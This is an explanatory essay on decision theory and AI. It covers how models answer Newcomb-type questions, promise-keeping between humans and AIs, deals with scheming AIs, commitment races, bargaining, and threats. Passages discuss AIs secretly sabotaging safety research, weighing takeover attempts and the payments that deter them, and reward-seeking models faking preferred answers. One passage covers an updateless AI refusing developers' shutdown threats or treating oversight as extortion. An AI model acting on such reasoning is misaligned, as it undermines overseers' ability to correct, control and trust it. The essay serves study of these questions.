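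Kimi's preference for CDT varied with the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, the original model answered yes in none of 20 attempts and the trained model in 18 of 20. When they asked whether LessWrong recommended irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered yes in none of 20. Its reasoning suggested that the mention of LessWrong led it to return to the view that cooperation was rational. Training raised the share of CDT answers to the question about the 2013 LessWrong survey from 11.8% to 25.4%, a smaller increase than on the open question.

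Training in games can influence a model's views on decision theory, but the trained model didn't apply one rule consistently. The researchers chose a very simple set-up so that the effect would be easy to produce. They think a company is very unlikely to train its models in such games. Training with many agents could create the same pressure less directly. That pressure would probably be weaker and noisier, but companies might do far more of this kind of training. Other training could also override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in released models.

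It is also unclear what the games taught. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that it should probably recommend defection in this set-up too. If the model's goal is to beat the group's average, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good, because everyone scores exactly the average in both cases. A model scores above the average if it alone defects and below it if it alone cooperates. An FDT agent that had this goal and understood the grading would therefore gain nothing by cooperating. Even so, Kimi's answers moved towards CDT, perhaps because the usual argument for defecting in this dilemma is causal.

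### Why do capable models reject CDT?

Better reasoning is the explanation that would matter most for convergence, because if models reject CDT as a result of understanding the problems more clearly, more capable systems should continue in that direction. The effect of longer thinking supports this explanation, as does the finding that overall capability predicts attitudes even after allowing for how well a model understands a scenario. But among humans, expertise is associated with the opposite view. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 70% of the decision theory specialists who chose a side took both boxes, as CDT recommends. Understanding the arguments therefore can't by itself explain both the models' answers and the specialists'.

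Some models may also reject CDT because they understand it poorly. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models' behaviour in Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 answers. On average, the models favoured EDT 84% of the time. They answered 93.8% of questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7% of questions about CDT. Poor understanding of CDT might explain some of the weaker models' preference for EDT, but it hardly explains Fable 5's, because Fable 5 makes almost no mistakes about either theory on DTBench.

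Training text may explain which alternative to CDT a model prefers. When Kimi rejected CDT, it mostly chose FDT or UDT, which were developed and discussed largely on LessWrong and in related research. A model that is trained on more of this material, or retains more of it, would become both more knowledgeable about decision theory and more sympathetic to these theories. That would produce a correlation between capability and attitude even if neither caused the other. Some other companies may also train their models on text that Claude wrote. If so, those models could pick up Claude's opinions without being trained on the original arguments, and the trend would remain when researchers leave out Anthropic's models.

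Longer thinking is not a clean test of this explanation, because a model that thinks for longer can recall more of the arguments it read in training, even though its weights stay the same. Anthropic's measurement shows that these arguments have more influence after more thought, but not whether they persuade because they are good or because they are familiar. A test would require models of similar ability whose training text contained different amounts of this literature. Existing models have read much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked on the problem separately.

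Models may also defer to others. One hypothesis is that Claude answers as it expects Anthropic would want it to. An informal test found a related deference to philosophers: telling models to ignore the philosophers' consensus and think about their own position made a big difference, even to the most capable ones. Fable took two boxes under the default wording and one box after the instruction. Yet when asked the open question of which theory is correct, Fable had chosen FDT every time. FDT recommends one box, so either that choice or the default two-boxing reflects something besides a settled view, and possibly both do. The test doesn't show whether Claude defers to Anthropic in particular.

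The models also did not always treat the questions as real choices. In one transcript, Mythos 5 considered XOR blackmail, a problem about whether to pay in response to a letter when paying would be good news but could not prevent any loss. It recognised the problem from *Functional Decision Theory*, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue against paying, noted that the "expected answer" was no, and gave that answer. Anthropic gives this transcript as an example of the model following FDT rather than EDT, but acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have played a part.

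In the stallholder game, Kimi wrote before any training that many similar puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation with a copy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspects it is being tested without saying so, so a model may have suspected a test even if its transcript doesn't mention one. More capable models are better at recognising a problem's source and the answer its writers prefer, so deference and awareness of testing could each make them agree more with FDT.

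Mallen's argument and the DTBench trend seem to conflict, but both can hold. A member of the team behind DTBench takes the trend as evidence that companies have not yet done much of the multi-agent training that would favour CDT. If so, the effect seen in Kimi may appear later, and the benchmark could help to detect it. Another commenter suspects that the trend comes from the character a model adopts from its training text, and that RL would push against it in tasks where the theories disagree. Companies may also be training their models towards FDT, by accident or on purpose. In each of these accounts, the future direction depends on what developers do, and none implies that greater capability must lead to one theory.

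### What models say and how they play

All of the DTBench results are about what models say. An attitude question puts nothing at stake, and the model's answer may not predict what it would do in a long task where cooperating with a copy lowered its own score. This gap also arises outside decision theory. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that it is unclear whether language models act on coherent beliefs, and they propose comparing the probabilities a model reports with its decisions. Researchers could ask a model how likely its copy is to match its move, then check whether it cooperates when the payoffs make that probability high enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. A causal reasoner would still defect.

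*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies games in which agents influence each other without causal contact. Chan notes that some recent models reason about *superrationality*, the idea that identical reasoners should expect to make the same choice, and that this seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperating with a different model also requires judging correctly whether it reasons similarly. A model that assumes others will reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan points to some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

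In the Kimi experiment, the model's behaviour and stated views shifted in the same direction. This surprised some readers, including one who had not expected an incentive to *act* like a causal reasoner to change what a model says about CDT in the abstract. He saw this as a good sign for honesty, but thought it made the DTBench trend harder to explain. If RL makes released models act causally and their stated views follow their behaviour, capable models should endorse CDT, but they don't. Either the incentive is weak in the training that companies use, or those models' views don't follow their behaviour as Kimi's did. In the second case, models could end up misreporting how they decide.

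The same reader predicts that the most capable models will choose as an FDT agent would in realistic decision environments, in line with what they say. Mallen's argument implies that any of them that seek reward will follow causal decision theory instead. A developer could not use a DTBench score to decide between these predictions, because a reward-seeking model that expected its graders to prefer FDT would have a causal reason to give FDT's answers.

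## Who can bind themselves, and what happens when both sides try?

A developer can't learn from a benchmark score whether an AI will keep a promise once it no longer needs the developer's help. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar difficulty between two people. A driver who is very good at reading faces finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man will no longer need the driver and would rather keep his money, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert.

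Suppose the hitchhiker is an AI. It needs something from a human today, such as computing power or internet access, and promises to return the favor later, when it may be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Let the help be worth 100 to the AI and let repayment cost it 10. The human helps only if she reads the AI as a *keeper*, an agent that will repay once it has the help. Her reading accuracy, q, is the probability that she correctly predicts what the AI will do. A keeper gets help with probability q and then repays, so keeping is worth

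q × (100 − 10) = 90q

A breaker gets help only when she misreads it, and repays nothing, so breaking is worth (1 − q) × 100. Keeping is the better policy when

90q > 100(1 − q)

that is, when q exceeds 100/190, or about 52.6%. The inequality from the first section would give 55%. The threshold is lower here because the AI repays only if it has received the help, whereas a cooperator in the twin dilemma bears her cost whatever her twin does. If repaying cost 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 66.7%.

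By the time the AI has to keep its promise, it already has the help. Causal and evidential reasoners therefore break the promise, just as they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, while an updateless reasoner keeps it. If the updateless reasoner's prior puts q at 90%, keeping the promise is worth 81 and breaking it is worth 10.

An updateful AI can get the help by binding itself beforehand. The rows below correspond to predictors A, B and C in the section on successors, and the reasons for the answers are the same.

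| When the AI can bind itself to repay | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the human reads it | Binds itself | Binds itself |
| After the reading, before it learns the result | Does not | Binds itself |
| After the help has arrived | Does not | Does not |

The table assumes that the AI has no other reason to repay, but often it will have one. If the human could offer the same help again next year, a causal AI repays as long as breaking its word would lower its chance of getting that help by more than 10 percentage points. This incentive is missing in the last deal, or when the AI no longer needs deals.

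The updateless AI repays only if its prior makes keeping its promise worth more than breaking it, not out of gratitude. If its prior is that humans can do no better than guess, q is 50%, keeping is worth 45 and breaking is worth 50, so it breaks its promise.

The human also needs a reason to help. Suppose she loses 4 by helping and gains 10 if repaid. She should then help if the chance of repayment is above 40%. If one AI in ten is a keeper and she can tell whether an AI is a keeper with 90% accuracy, half of the AIs that look like keepers really are. At 80% accuracy only 31% are, so she should turn them all away. Her judgments can be accurate enough to make honesty the AI's best policy but too inaccurate for her to rely on.

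*Honorable AI*, a LessWrong essay, applies Parfit's hitchhiker to a promise between humans and an AI. Humans would look for an honourable AI of roughly human ability and offer it the freedom to become much more powerful. In return, the AI would promise to prevent anyone from building another such AI for 1,000 years and to leave humanity half the universe. The essay concedes that humans would read the AI less well than Parfit's driver reads faces, and that an AI which realises people are looking for an honourable one has a reason to fake honour. Training an AI to write good essays about Parfit's hitchhiker would not help, because the training would reward the essays rather than the promise-keeping that humans need.

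The essay's account of honour needs only an agent that never lies and can reliably bind itself, so the AI doesn't have to be updateless. If asked whether it will repay, such an agent can't truthfully say yes until it has become an agent that will. If it prefers the deal to nothing, it binds itself and then says yes. A causal reasoner with these two traits would do the same, because its answer causes the human to help. The human then has to judge whether the AI ever lies, and whether its commitment will last through what the essay suggests could be a million years of subjective time.

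### Deals that don't rely on the AI's decision theory

Researchers who propose actual deals with AI systems mostly avoid making them depend on the AI's decision theory. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider deals with *schemers*, AIs that secretly work against their developers to pursue their own goals. An *early* schemer has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares its goals. It can expect to be replaced by a more capable model, probably one with different goals, so it may have little to lose by making a deal with humans.

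Under the proposed deal, the AI stops sabotaging safety research, shows how it is misaligned and reports the security holes it knows about. The developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees pursue the AI's interests. Most of the money stays in escrow, perhaps for years, until humans have the tools to verify whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

In this arrangement the AI delivers first and the humans pay later, so the humans are in the hitchhiker's position. Redwood Research therefore identifies the credibility of human promises as the main bottleneck. It proposes institutional remedies: trustees with legal duties, money set aside in advance, and a record of keeping smaller promises. It adds in a footnote that humans may have acausal reasons to keep their word, but the scheme doesn't depend on those reasons.

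Escrow also gives the AI a reason to keep its own promises, even if it reasons causally. Suppose breaking the deal would save the AI 10, but it would forfeit a payment worth 20 if investigators later found out. It keeps the deal if it thinks the chance of being found out is more than half. Unlike Parfit's driver, the investigators don't need to read the AI's policy in advance. But if the AI could break the deal by seizing control, there might be no investigators left, so escrow gives little protection against an AI that expects a takeover to succeed.

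Lukas Finnveden's *notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* include an example of how distrust increases the share of resources humans must offer an AI to deter a takeover attempt. Suppose humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There is perhaps a 50% chance that they would follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by a further 50% because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, which is enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. At the same discounts, an offer of a share s deters only an AI whose chance of success is below s/4. An early schemer with a 1% chance would therefore accept just over 4% of future resources. An AI with a 30% chance would refuse even all of them.

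The calculation assumes an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if its attempt fails. An AI that wants something modest would need a smaller payment, but Finnveden expects that some humans would probably repay it even without a formal promise, so making one would add less. He also suggests paying for results. For example, a company might offer an AI $1 billion to spend, subject to safety checks, for convincing evidence that it is misaligned.

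Humans can try to make the AI discount their promises less. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that companies never deceive AIs about deals, reserve a special string of text for statements they guarantee to be true, and compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping humans. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a sample company policy. The company would block outsiders from using the special strings, review every use each quarter, and keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could compensate them later. The draft leaves the details of compensation open. It also acknowledges that a model might suspect the company of faking the public discussion of the policy.

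### Races to commit first

The hitchhiker and the driver both gain if the hitchhiker can bind himself. Binding can also let one side gain by making the other worse off. In the game of Chicken from the section on updateless agents, a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other can only choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, so he swerves.

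In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will often want to bind themselves as early as possible. Such agents ignore how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they exploit anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever others have already fixed. When two of them meet, the one who commits first does better.

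Here, the side that moves "first" is the one the other side adapts to, even if it acts later. If an AI works out in January what a government will insist on in June, and plans around it, the government has in effect moved first.

| Human | AI | What happens | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to what is already fixed | Bound itself first | The human swerves | −1 | 0 |
| Bound herself first | Responds to what is already fixed | The AI swerves | 0 | −1 |
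| Bound herself without seeing the AI's commitment | Bound itself without seeing hers | They crash | −10 | −10 |

In the first pairing, the human loses even if she knows what the AI has done and why. In the second, the AI's greater intelligence doesn't help it, because its best reply to a driver who can't swerve is still to swerve. A human commitment can therefore constrain a far more capable causal or evidential AI, provided the AI believes the commitment and has not already bound itself.

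An updateless AI is harder to constrain in this way. Like the updateless Alice, it keeps driving straight, whatever it sees, if its prior probability that the human is a driver who never swerves is below 10%. If she has thrown away her steering wheel, they crash, even though she committed first and the AI knew it.

Time pressure makes crashes more likely. Suppose two drivers who have not committed would toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. Let b be the probability that the other driver binds himself at the same moment as she does. If she binds herself, she gets −10b on average. If she holds back, she gets −1 when he binds himself and −0.5 when he doesn't. Binding is better when

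10b < b + 0.5(1 − b)

or when b is below about 5.3%. Now suppose she is sure that if she waits, he will use the time to commit. Waiting is then worth −1, and she binds herself whenever b is below 10%. Her suspicion has nearly doubled the risk of a crash that she will accept.

The same suspicion gives agents less time to think before they commit. Kokotajlo argues that they would collectively benefit from learning more first, but each has an incentive to commit sooner. They may therefore fix their policies before they understand what those policies commit them to. He describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully.

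Two standard rules for a fair bargain, the Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, can lead to considerably different divisions. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, in simple cases, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose an AI and a human community are dividing ten units of energy and get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI gains one unit of benefit from each unit of energy. The community gains two, but only from its first five units of energy, because it can't use more. Each side could therefore gain at most 10 units of benefit.

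- Under the Nash rule they take five units each. The AI gains 5 and the community 10, for a product of 50.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the AI takes 6⅔ units and the community 3⅓. Each gains 6⅔, two-thirds of its maximum.

If the community has bound itself to refuse less than five units and the AI has bound itself to refuse less than 6⅔, both sides get nothing, even though neither set out to cheat the other.

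Kokotajlo describes his claims as "weakly held" and isn't certain that races will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that an agent only needs to finish its own commitment before it looks at the other side's, so it can think for as long as it likes by delaying that look. Others similarly suggest that an AI could settle how it wants to bargain before thinking about what particular rivals will do.

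The post's writer soon found a flaw in his solution. An agent that refuses to yield to anyone could do better by making an exception for rivals who bound themselves before they could have known of the exception. It would avoid some crashes, and no rival could have bound itself to exploit an exception it couldn't have known about. But if many agents reason this way, binding oneself rashly and in ignorance becomes a winning strategy again. A commenter replied that refusing to yield to such a rival still punishes the earlier agent who chose to become immovable. The punishment works only if the earlier agent could at least roughly foresee the refusal, and the writer became less sure that races end fairly.

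### Turning down unfair offers some of the time

If an agent accepts any offer that is better than nothing, others will offer it almost nothing. If it refuses every offer it considers unfair, it loses the whole deal whenever someone honestly disagrees about fairness. Yudkowsky popularised a middle policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers, but rarely enough that the other side does no better by making them than by making fair ones.

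Suppose an AI proposes how to divide ten units, and nobody gets anything if the human refuses. She thinks five each is fair. If the AI proposes to keep six, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The AI then expects slightly less than

6 × 5/6 = 5

so it would have done better to propose an even split. At an acceptance rate of 82%, for example, the AI expects 4.92 and the human 3.28. For larger demands she accepts less often, with a probability just under five divided by what the AI wants to keep.

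| The AI keeps | Human accepts just under | AI expects just under | Human expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fair) | always accepts | exactly 5 | exactly 5 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 5 | 0.56 |

The human must be able to hold to this policy. An updateful human who is offered four units accepts every time, because she prefers four to nothing. The AI must also believe that the human will hold to the policy. Suppose the policy is to accept four units 82% of the time. If the AI is less than 93% sure that she follows it, the AI still expects to get more than five units by demanding six. If the policy were to accept only half the time, being one-third sure would be enough to deter the AI. A human whose policy is hard for the AI to verify therefore has to refuse more often to get the same deterrent effect, and she loses more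 deals to honest disagreement.

The policy reduces what the two sides lose by disagreeing, but doesn't eliminate the loss. In the energy example, the community considers five units fair and the AI wants 6⅔. The community accepts with a probability just under 5 ÷ 6⅔ = 75%, so they reach a deal about three times in four instead of never. A wider disagreement makes a deal less likely. If each side thinks it deserves eight of the ten units, the responder accepts a demand for eight only a quarter of the time.

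Critics object that even very capable agents may not agree about what is fair. They may use different decision theories, and one agent's choice of the fair policy doesn't imply that its counterpart has chosen it too. An agent can adapt if it expects others to insist on fairness, but it has a reason to commit to a high demand if it expects them to adapt. If an AI has already bound itself to demand six, the human's occasional refusals can't deter it and only reduce her average payoff from 4 to 3.28.

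How much this matters depends on what share of AIs are like this. Suppose a share h have bound themselves to demand six, while the rest offer an even split to anyone who would punish a higher demand and demand six from everyone else. The human's policy of occasional refusal then earns her 3.28h + 5(1 − h) on average, compared with 4 if she always accepts, so it is better as long as h is below about 58%. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the policy in general, but whether she should adopt it depends on her estimate of how other agents bargain.

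*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes a related way to limit the damage when both sides commit without knowing the other's commitment. Each side claims a share of a pie. If the claims overlap, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim left over, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both claim 50 + d per cent, each gets 50 − 3d, so a small overlap does little damage, but two claims of 60% leave each side with 20%. The extra half-point is meant to discourage bluffing. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who claims only 30%, and would lose nothing by trying.

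Refusal gives the human no leverage if the AI can take what it wants. Suppose the AI would get four units by force if talks failed. The human would then have to refuse a demand for six more than half the time to make it worth less than five to the AI. If force would get the AI five or more, it would never do better by offering five than by demanding six, however often she refused. The post's writer concedes this too, and expects a superintelligence to bargain with its equals but to ignore humanity "like ants".

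### Waiting before a commitment binds

Another proposal would give agents time to discover that their commitments conflict. Everyone would register commitments with a shared system, such as a public computer network or an international body, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period.

Suppose the period is one minute. The AI registers "I will drive on" after one second, and the human registers the same after two, before she has seen the AI's commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Here, each has until its own minute ends to send a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, and only the one that registered second may make its decision conditional on the other's. The human chooses to withdraw if the AI confirms. The AI confirms, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of −10.

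The decisions are sealed because the two sides would otherwise race to announce that they will stand firm. To enforce this, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on the later party's, so that they can replace two hasty commitments with something better. In one example with different payoffs, the later driver offers to stop, to admit publicly that his rival is braver and to pay her 1. He gets −1 instead of −20, and she gets 11 instead of 10.

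The delay prevents accidental crashes, but whoever registers first, usually the faster party, still has an advantage. The later party can also confirm unconditionally and hope that the earlier one backs down. The biggest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system. An AI that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need a registry, and other agents can't avoid a crash by declaring that its commitment doesn't count. They could agree in advance to penalise commitments made outside the registry, but each would prefer to leave the penalising to the others.

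### How humans and AIs compare

An AI with access to its own code could bind itself in seconds, for any purpose. Kokotajlo points out that people can't summon a lifelong commitment at will. Governments and companies can make commitments that outlast a person's resolve, but they need contracts, votes or legislation. Humans have the advantage of acting before a given AI exists, and it may learn about their laws and published policies in training.

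Developers also control the negotiations with an early AI. They can erase its memory and start again, so they could try a hundred offers and keep the lowest one it accepts. An AI that expects this has a reason to fix its lowest acceptable offer in advance and hold to it in every conversation. Developers lose this advantage once the AI runs on computers they don't control.

Each side finds it hard to verify the other's promises, for different reasons. Humans can copy an AI's weights and test it in situations they choose, but they can't yet read its intentions reliably. The AI sees mostly what its developers show it. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can already implant plausible false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. Cryptography offers the AI limited help. Finnveden knows of no scheme that would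 let a language model check a secret key without outside tools, and the developer could have tampered with those tools.

The *Taxonomy* is more hopeful about AIs that do AI research inside a company. To be useful, such an AI needs accurate knowledge of the field, including how well developers can deceive models. It could then judge whether faking a deal would have cost the company more than honouring it, which would make human promises more believable. But the AI could use the same knowledge to identify which parts of its work the company can't check, where it could cheat safely, so its own promises would be no safer to rely on.

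Humans also have trouble keeping commitments over time. A company's leadership may change, and a later government may cancel what an earlier one agreed. Humans today have no authority to promise resources that belong to people in the distant future. An AI can't own property or enforce a contract in court, so it may lose even money that has already reached its account. The *Taxonomy* therefore favours payments that the AI can verify and use straight away, and that nobody can take back.

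AIs have a different weakness. A model may make a promise in one conversation that its other copies don't know about or don't regard as theirs. The model's goals may also vary with the prompt or drift with further training. Developers could train the model on documents about the deal so that every copy knows of it, but a copy could know of the promise without being bound by it. How much this matters depends on what the humans want from the deal. A single copy can demonstrate misalignment by cooperating once. Useful research may require many copies to cooperate over a longer period, and a promise not to seize power is of little use unless almost every copy in a position to break it keeps it for years.

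## How does each kind of agent respond to threats?

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to do harm. A *threat* is a conditional commitment to harm a target, made to change what the target does, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. The threatener therefore gains only if the target gives in, so it has a reason to find out in advance which targets will. The target's choice then resembles Newcomb's problem, because whether she would give in affects whether she is threatened at all.

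### Threats, warnings, punishments and trades

A developer could tell an AI any of the following:

- The developer will shut the AI down unless it hands over some money it has earned. Shutting it down would cost the developer a useful system, and the only purpose is to get the money. This is a threat.
- The developer will shut the AI down if it fails a safety test. The developer would do this even if saying so had no effect on the AI, so this is a *warning*.
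- The developer is shutting the AI down because it broke into another company's servers. This is a *punishment*, which responds to something the target has already done. (If the developer announced the rule beforehand to deter break-ins, the announcement was also a threat, though one that most people would approve of.)
- The developer will give the AI more computing power if it finishes a project. This is a *trade*, because it leaves the AI better off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

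Sorting cases this way requires a default, which is what the speaker would have done if it couldn't influence the other side. People often disagree about the default. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but they ask how this agent differs from one who insists on $50, or from a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

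The same difficulty affects the first item on the list. A developer who demands money from an AI to keep it running is extorting it if the AI is entitled to keep running, but is charging rent if running the AI is a favour that the developer may withdraw at any time. An AI that refused to give in to any threat, but had an unusual view of the default, might treat ordinary oversight as extortion.

### One threat, worked through

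Suppose a threatener demands 30 and will otherwise inflict harm worth 100. It threatens only the targets it reads as payers, and q is the probability that it reads a target correctly. A payer receives a threat with probability q and then pays, so she expects to lose 30q. A refuser receives one only when the threatener misreads her, so she expects to lose 100(1 − q). Refusing is the better policy when

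100(1 − q) < 30q

that is, when q is above 100/130, or about 0.77.

| Reading accuracy q | Refuser expects to lose | Payer expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.77 | 23 | 23.1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 28.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 29.7 |

Being predictable helps an agent that refuses threats and hurts one that pays. The prediction accuracy above which refusing is the better policy also rises with the size of the threatened harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 97%.

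Once the threat has arrived, an updateful target compares a loss of 30 with a loss of 100. A causal reasoner pays because paying prevents the harm. An evidential reasoner also pays, because learning that she is a refuser would now only tell her that she is about to lose 100. Before the threat, it would have been good news, since it would have suggested that no threat was coming. If either reasoner is unsure that the threatener will carry out the threat, she pays as long as she thinks the chance is above 30%. An updateless target whose prior put q at 0.95 refuses, even though she knows that the threatener has misread her and that she will lose 100.

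Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case with much larger stakes, called *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each if published. She writes a program that will publish it within 24 hours unless the victim sends $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. In their version she always identifies payers, so a payer always loses $1,000. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays.

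Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would pay to bind themselves to refuse threats, if they could do so early enough. Critics accept this, just as causal theorists accept that it would be worth binding oneself early to one-box, but they still think it irrational to refuse once the threat has been made. Others suggest that the two sides are answering different questions, one about which act is rational now and the other about which commitments an agent should have made earlier and kept. On either view, someone choosing whom to threaten only needs to know what the target will do.

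### When a threat is worth making

The threatener's decision theory also matters. Suppose carrying out the threat leaves it 20 worse off. Once the target has refused, an updateful threatener has nothing to gain by following through, so it won't unless it has committed itself in advance or has a reputation to protect. The blackmailer's unstoppable program is one such commitment. An updateless threatener doesn't need the program if its policy of threatening and following through looked worthwhile from the start.

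The policy is profitable if the chance P that a threatened target pays satisfies

30P > 20(1 − P)

that is, if P is above 40%. P depends on how common payers are as well as on q. A threatener with 95% accuracy can continue profitably until payers make up only about 3.4% of all targets. With 60% accuracy, it has to stop once they fall below about 31%, because too many of the targets it reads as payers are refusers. Widespread refusal therefore protects everyone from threateners who read badly, including the remaining payers, though it does much less against those who read well.

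### Threats between humans and an AI

Suppose a powerful AI makes threats against humans and predicts their responses with 95% accuracy. A refuser expects to lose 5, and a payer expects to lose 28.5. Most people are probably payers, because they would give in once threatened even if they had resolved not to. Bluffing wouldn't help a payer, because the AI predicts what she would actually do. To avoid the extra loss of 23.5, she would have to become a refuser before the AI makes its prediction, for example by giving control of her money to an institution whose rules forbid such payments.

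Now suppose humans threaten an AI with shutdown to make it give something up, and read it with only 60% accuracy. An updateful AI pays once it receives the threat. An updateless AI whose prior puts q at 0.6 pays too, because paying costs it 18 on average and refusing costs it 40. If the humans became better at reading AIs, and the AI's prior allowed for this, the result would depend on its decision theory:

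| | Humans collect at q = 0.6 | Humans collect at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| From an updateful AI | 18 | 28.5 |
| From an updateless AI | 18 | 0 |

Better interpretability would make threats more worthwhile against an updateful AI and useless against an updateless one. If the humans' predictions were 95% accurate, they would wrongly predict 5% of the time that the updateless AI would give in. After threatening it, they would have to either back down or shut down a system they wanted to keep.

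These values of q are illustrative, and humans who can run copies of an AI may predict it with more than 60% accuracy. The 60% case also assumes that humans keep making threats however many AIs refuse. If thousands of copies share a policy of refusing and humans find out, humans no longer gain by making threats, and the AI loses almost nothing by refusing. An updateless AI that expects humans to find out would refuse even if they were bad at predicting any single copy.

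A policy of refusing to give in to threats protects an agent only from harm that someone inflicts because they expect the agent to give in. If developers would shut down any AI that failed a safety test, whether or not it gives in to threats, an AI that fails can't avoid shutdown by having this policy.

### Threateners that don't predict

Some threateners commit to their threats regardless of the target. One might, for example, have programmed itself long ago to threaten everyone it meets. Refusing then costs 100 and paying costs 30, and since the threat comes either way, an updateless target pays, as the other kinds of agent do. A comment on the LessWrong page *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* makes the same point, that a target should refuse only if refusing would have prevented the threat. It compares facing a threat that refusing would not have prevented to playing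 a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "Defect" written on it.

The target may not know which kind of threatener she faces. Let β be the proportion of threateners who threaten everyone, while the rest read targets with 95% accuracy. Refusing is the better policy when

100β + 5(1 − β) < 30β + 28.5(1 − β)

that is, when β is below about 25%. Above that, an updateless target gives in to all of them unless she can tell them apart.

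If an agent can tell which threateners predict her response, she can refuse those and give in to the rest. But threateners would then gain by committing to their threats before they know anything about her, as in a commitment race.

### XOR blackmail

In the cases so far, evidential reasoners have responded to threats as causal ones do. They part ways in XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

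- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, so an evidential reasoner who receives it infers that the house has no termites if she pays and has them if she doesn't. A loss of $1,000 is better news than a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays. A causal reasoner keeps her money because paying can't remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because her policy affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

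| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes, loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1%, an agent who pays loses $10,990 on average and gets nothing for the extra $990, since one who refuses loses $10,000. The LessWrong page *termite dilemma* points out that the agent who refuses even gets a free warning when she has termites.

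Yudkowsky and Soares note that the evidential reasoner pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't apply. Her mistake, if it is one, comes from updating on the letter. Before it arrives, learning that she would pay in response to such letters gives her no evidence about termites, so if she chose her policy then, she would refuse.

David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", choosing acts because they would be good news and not because they do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but argue that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it, because FDT also recommends taking one box. In XOR blackmail, only EDT, of the three theories, recommends paying.

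Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't offer to remove them. It also isn't a threat by the definition above, since the predictor doesn't commit to doing any harm. But the predictor can still take money from evidential reasoners without benefiting them.

In at least one case of an ordinary threat, the evidential reasoner does better than the causal one. Suppose a threatener who reads targets with 95% accuracy has already read this one, who can still bind herself and doesn't yet know whether a threat is coming. An evidential reasoner binds herself and a causal reasoner does not, as with the hitchhiker's promise.

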